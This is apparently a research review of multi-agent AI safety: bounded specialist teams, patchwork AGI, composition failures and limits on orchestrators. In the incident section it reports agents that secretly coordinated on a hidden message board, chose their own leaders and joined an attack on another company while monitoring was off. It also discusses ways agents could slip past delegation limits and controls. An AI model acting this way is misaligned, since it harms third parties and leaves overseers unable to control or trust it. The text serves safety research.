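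Checks between agents are also less useful if the agents make the same mistakes. Suppose an agent gets 10% of its answers wrong and a verifier overlooks 10% of wrong answers. If their errors are independent, only 1% of all answers are wrong and get through, but this rises to 10% if the verifier misses every mistake the agent makes. Voting has the same weakness. A majority of 101 independent voters who are each right 60% of the time will be right about 98% of the time, but 101 copies that always agree will be right only 60% of the time. Hyland and colleagues therefore recommend using different models, data or sources of evidence wherever safety depends on a second opinion.

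### What the proposal costs

Hyland and colleagues don't recommend bounded teams for every job. A single model can do better when each step depends on the last or when the work requires one view of the whole. Teams use time and computation to coordinate, and restricting each member yields less general ability from the same computing power. The researchers consider these drawbacks well worth accepting where a bounded team makes a system easier to check and govern.

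Some work, such as open-ended research, may be hard to divide. Hyland and colleagues would let a more general agent or a person do it, but would grant such generality only as a deliberate choice.

A harder objection is that planning, persuasion and technical knowledge have both good and harmful uses, so developers may be unable to remove the dangerous part. Hyland and colleagues reply that developers can still separate knowledge from authority, planning from execution, and proposals from approval. A powerful planner may then be acceptable if it can't carry out its own plans. This reply changes the proposal more than they acknowledge. The planner still has the dangerous ability, so it isn't a limited specialist in the sense that Drexler's translation system is, and safety depends on what the other parts of the system let it do.

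Fine-tuning a model on a narrow task can also make it behave harmfully on unrelated problems, according to evidence cited by Hyland and colleagues. An agent with little foresight may choose a disastrous shortcut in a long task because it can't see the consequences.

The paper reports no experiments of its own. It points out that firms, scientific communities and multicellular organisms all achieve things that no member could achieve alone. These analogies are good evidence that limited parts can form a capable whole, but weak evidence that the whole will be safe, since firms also collude and evade their regulators. Hyland and colleagues call for benchmarks that compare bounded teams with single models on the same tasks with the same resources.

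### General ability from a patchwork

A group of limited agents that can do difficult work may also become dangerous. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin et al., 2025) argues that AGI may first appear as a network of agents that have complementary skills but are not individually AGIs. The paper calls this the patchwork AGI hypothesis.

In the proposal's example, four agents together produce a financial analysis that none of them can produce alone. Agent A divides up the job. Agent B searches for news and company filings, agent C extracts figures such as revenue from the filings, and agent D writes code to analyse the trends. Agent A then combines the results.

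Tomašev and colleagues expect economic pressure to create such networks. Businesses often don't need the most powerful model, so there is a market for cheaper specialists, and shared communication standards make it easier for agents to find each other and exchange work. General ability might build up slowly as the network gains skills, or appear suddenly when somebody introduces a better orchestrator. The network might not need an orchestrator if agents can buy or borrow each other's skills. People could also supply abilities the agents lack, for instance by doing physical tasks for a group of agents that sets its own goals.

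This might go unnoticed, because tests of individual agents wouldn't reveal it. Tomašev and colleagues suggest tracking the hardest tasks that a group can do but no single member can, and looking for stable clusters of agents that exchange a lot of information.

The financial report is an imagined example of how skills can combine, and it is a long way from general intelligence. Single agents have also improved quickly. Moonshot's K3, working as a single agent, outscored the earlier K2.5 swarm at finding obscure facts online. General ability may therefore appear in one model before it appears in a patchwork. That would weaken the prediction that the patchwork comes first, but general agents can combine their abilities too.

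A group of agents might also develop dangerous abilities or goals that nobody could attribute to any individual member. Hammond and colleagues warned of this in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), as Anderson, a strategist at the Cooperative AI Foundation, recalls in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (2026).

Here, "goal" means a description that helps predict behaviour. An observer can predict a lot of what a termite colony does by assuming that it is trying to build a mound, though the same assumption may not help with a single termite. Similarly, a social network might run many moderation bots that each try to increase engagement or remove certain posts. Together they could steadily push users towards one political view, even though no bot has that aim.

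Actor-critic methods, which are standard in reinforcement learning, show how two limited parts can together produce planning that neither can do alone. The actor chooses actions but considers only the present step, while the critic only estimates how much reward will follow. When the critic's estimates are used to train the actor, the pair can learn to act for long-term reward. This doesn't show that a group of language models will develop a harmful goal.

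Tomašev and colleagues agree with much of Hyland and colleagues' proposal. They note that developers who build a modular AGI on purpose could include safeguards from the start, and they worry more about networks that nobody designed. For these, they recommend controlled markets, cut off from the open internet and critical infrastructure, where people check important outputs before they take effect. They also recommend safety standards for individual agents, monitoring and regulation as further layers of defence. Hyland and colleagues accept that agents could reassemble a dangerous combination of abilities by delegating to each other. The two groups differ mainly in whether they assume that somebody controls the connections between agents.

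### Are the specialists limited in ability or only in habit?

Drexler expected a service to lack abilities outside its task. By contrast, the members of the collectives in Ngo's essay are each generally intelligent, may start as copies of one model, and can take on several roles. If one stops planning, another can take over.

Today's language-model teams resemble Ngo's collectives more than Drexler's services, and solo tests have shown that even an agent that mostly waits for its partner may be able to do the whole job. It therefore matters a great deal what keeps a specialist in its role:

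| What limits the agent | What could remove the limit |
|---|---|
| It never learned the skill | Further training, or instructions from an agent that has the skill |
| It lacks a tool or permission | Somebody grants access, or another agent acts on its behalf |
| Its instructions or habits keep it in one role | New instructions, or a partner that stops working |

Hyland and colleagues would reply that a missing permission can be enough to limit even a very able agent. This is a good reply as long as the permission system is secure and no other agent will act on the limited agent's behalf. Withholding permissions doesn't help with harms that need only words, such as persuading a user to do something dangerous.

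Researchers could compare the two kinds of specialist by building one team from small models, each trained on a single job, and another from copies of a general model with restricted tools. They would adjust the teams until both did the ordinary work equally well. Then they would give each agent its teammates' tools and test whether it could do their jobs alone, before and after a fixed amount of further training. If the small models still failed after the training while the copies succeeded at once, narrow training would have produced a real limit on ability. If the small models caught up after a little training, that limit would offer only brief protection.

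### Does the danger lie in the parts or the combination?

Models that are individually limited can be combined to do what none of them does alone. Hyland and colleagues acknowledge the general problem in a formula:

P₁ ∧ … ∧ Pₙ ⇏ G

Each P is a guarantee about one component, and G is the guarantee developers want for the whole system. The formula means that the component guarantees together don't necessarily imply G. For example, suppose a company wants to spend no more than €500 in total and lets each of its ten purchasing agents spend up to €100. The agents can all obey their own limits and still spend €1,000 together.

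*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) gives a mathematical version. It calls a system unsafe if any of its agents ever asks to run a program from a forbidden set, and an agent safe in isolation if it never does so when alone, whatever its input. In one example, both agents are safe in isolation because one never makes any request and the other always stops without making one when alone. But testing each agent alone on every possible input wouldn't show what the second does after receiving a message from the first. The example shows that agents can be safe in isolation but unsafe together, though not how often this happens in real teams.

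Anderson draws a similar lesson from recent incidents. In one, OpenAI set tens of thousands of agents to work independently on a very hard security test. According to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026), about 1,200 of them found each other on a hidden message board and formed a hierarchy, and roughly 700 joined an attack on another company. The incident shows that agents can open a channel their developers didn't plan for, and Hyland and colleagues' argument depends on there being no such channels. It doesn't show that a bounded system would fail, because these agents were copies of general models, not limited specialists, and OpenAI had switched off its monitoring for these tests.

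Coordination doesn't always make agents much more capable, though. Anderson also reports an Anthropic experiment in which coordinated agents found about as many software flaws as separate ones, after the researchers adjusted for how much text each group processed. Anderson thinks coordination helps more in real attacks, where agents have to link their findings and act before anyone responds.

Hyland and colleagues draw a team's abilities as a shape that covers everything the task requires while staying inside a safety boundary, the level at which each ability becomes dangerous. They note that this assumes harm requires too much of a single ability. If modest amounts of several abilities are enough, a team could stay below every threshold and still be dangerous. They say researchers need to prove when guarantees about the parts carry over to the whole. Until then, they write, modularity is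 "an engineering heuristic rather than a safety guarantee".

An experiment would have to distinguish the effect of combining abilities from the effect of making more attempts. If five agents each solve 10% of a set of problems independently, about 41% of the problems (1 − 0.9⁵) will be solved by at least one agent, so a team that solves 41% may not have gained any new ability. Researchers could give the same agents a harmless stand-in for a forbidden task and the same total computation under three conditions: working separately, exchanging messages through narrow interfaces, and talking freely. If only the agents that talked freely beat the separate ones, the interfaces would be preventing the agents from combining their abilities. If the agents with narrow interfaces also beat the separate ones, the contracts would be failing to prevent this. If the separate agents did as well as either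 team, developers should worry more about the individual agents.

### Who limits the coordinator?

A team of specialists needs a way to divide the work. Hyland and colleagues warn that an orchestrator with unrestricted access to information and tools would recreate the general system at a higher level. In the email example, an orchestrator that could read the private summaries, see the web pages and tell the third agent what to send would combine the three abilities that the design separated.

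They suggest giving orchestrators narrow mandates, having several of them check each other, publishing the rules for assigning work, and sending risky decisions to people. They would also spread coordination over several levels or institutions where necessary. Removing the orchestrator's own tools is not enough, because it can still use the workers' tools by giving them orders. And a supervisor that has to recognize a harmful plan from its separate assignments may need nearly as much information as the orchestrator, which raises the same problem.

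Tomašev and colleagues' scenario is harder still, because a patchwork may have no official coordinator to restrict. Agents can also become leaders without being appointed. Axios reports that the agent that created the hidden message board later handed its work to a successor with more computing resources, which then assigned jobs to the others, although OpenAI had chosen neither agent to lead.

Training could influence whom the workers obey. In another essay, *Multi-agent safety*, Ngo proposed rewarding agents for following human instructions in a simulated world, especially instructions that conflict with their other aims. A reader objected that agents might obey only because doing so helped them survive or gain resources. Ngo hoped to prevent this by starting these rewards early in training, before such aims became fixed.

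A related proposal from the same series, *Shaping safer goals*, would train two agents together. The planner receives detailed instructions for a task it can't do alone. The worker can act and earns the same reward, but it sees only short commands from the planner. The instructions change partway through, and the worker practises with many different planners, so it does best by always listening to the planner. The hope is that the worker will have no aims beyond following instructions, and that each agent will be safe when used alone. The series describes all its techniques as speculative brainstorming.

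A worker that obeys any planner will also obey a bad one. Anderson reports that OpenAI blames the incident partly on training agents to work under an orchestrator, which it believes made them more willing to defer to other agents. But training workers to resist outside instructions and stick to their own task may make them harder to correct. Ideally, a worker would obey only people and authorized coordinators, but it would need to be able to tell them from everyone else. Another reader of *Multi-agent safety* pointed out that agents in such a world would gain by imitating whoever gives the orders.

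Researchers could test the proposed limits by giving a coordinator a harmless but forbidden goal that it can reach only by combining several actions its workers are permitted to take. They would compare a coordinator with full access, one with a narrow mandate, and a pair of coordinators that must agree on every assignment. They would also train the workers to different degrees of obedience. For each arrangement, they would record how often the team reached the forbidden goal and how much of its normal work it finished. Another team would have a shared message channel but no coordinator. If one of its agents began to direct the rest, limiting the official coordinator would not be enough.
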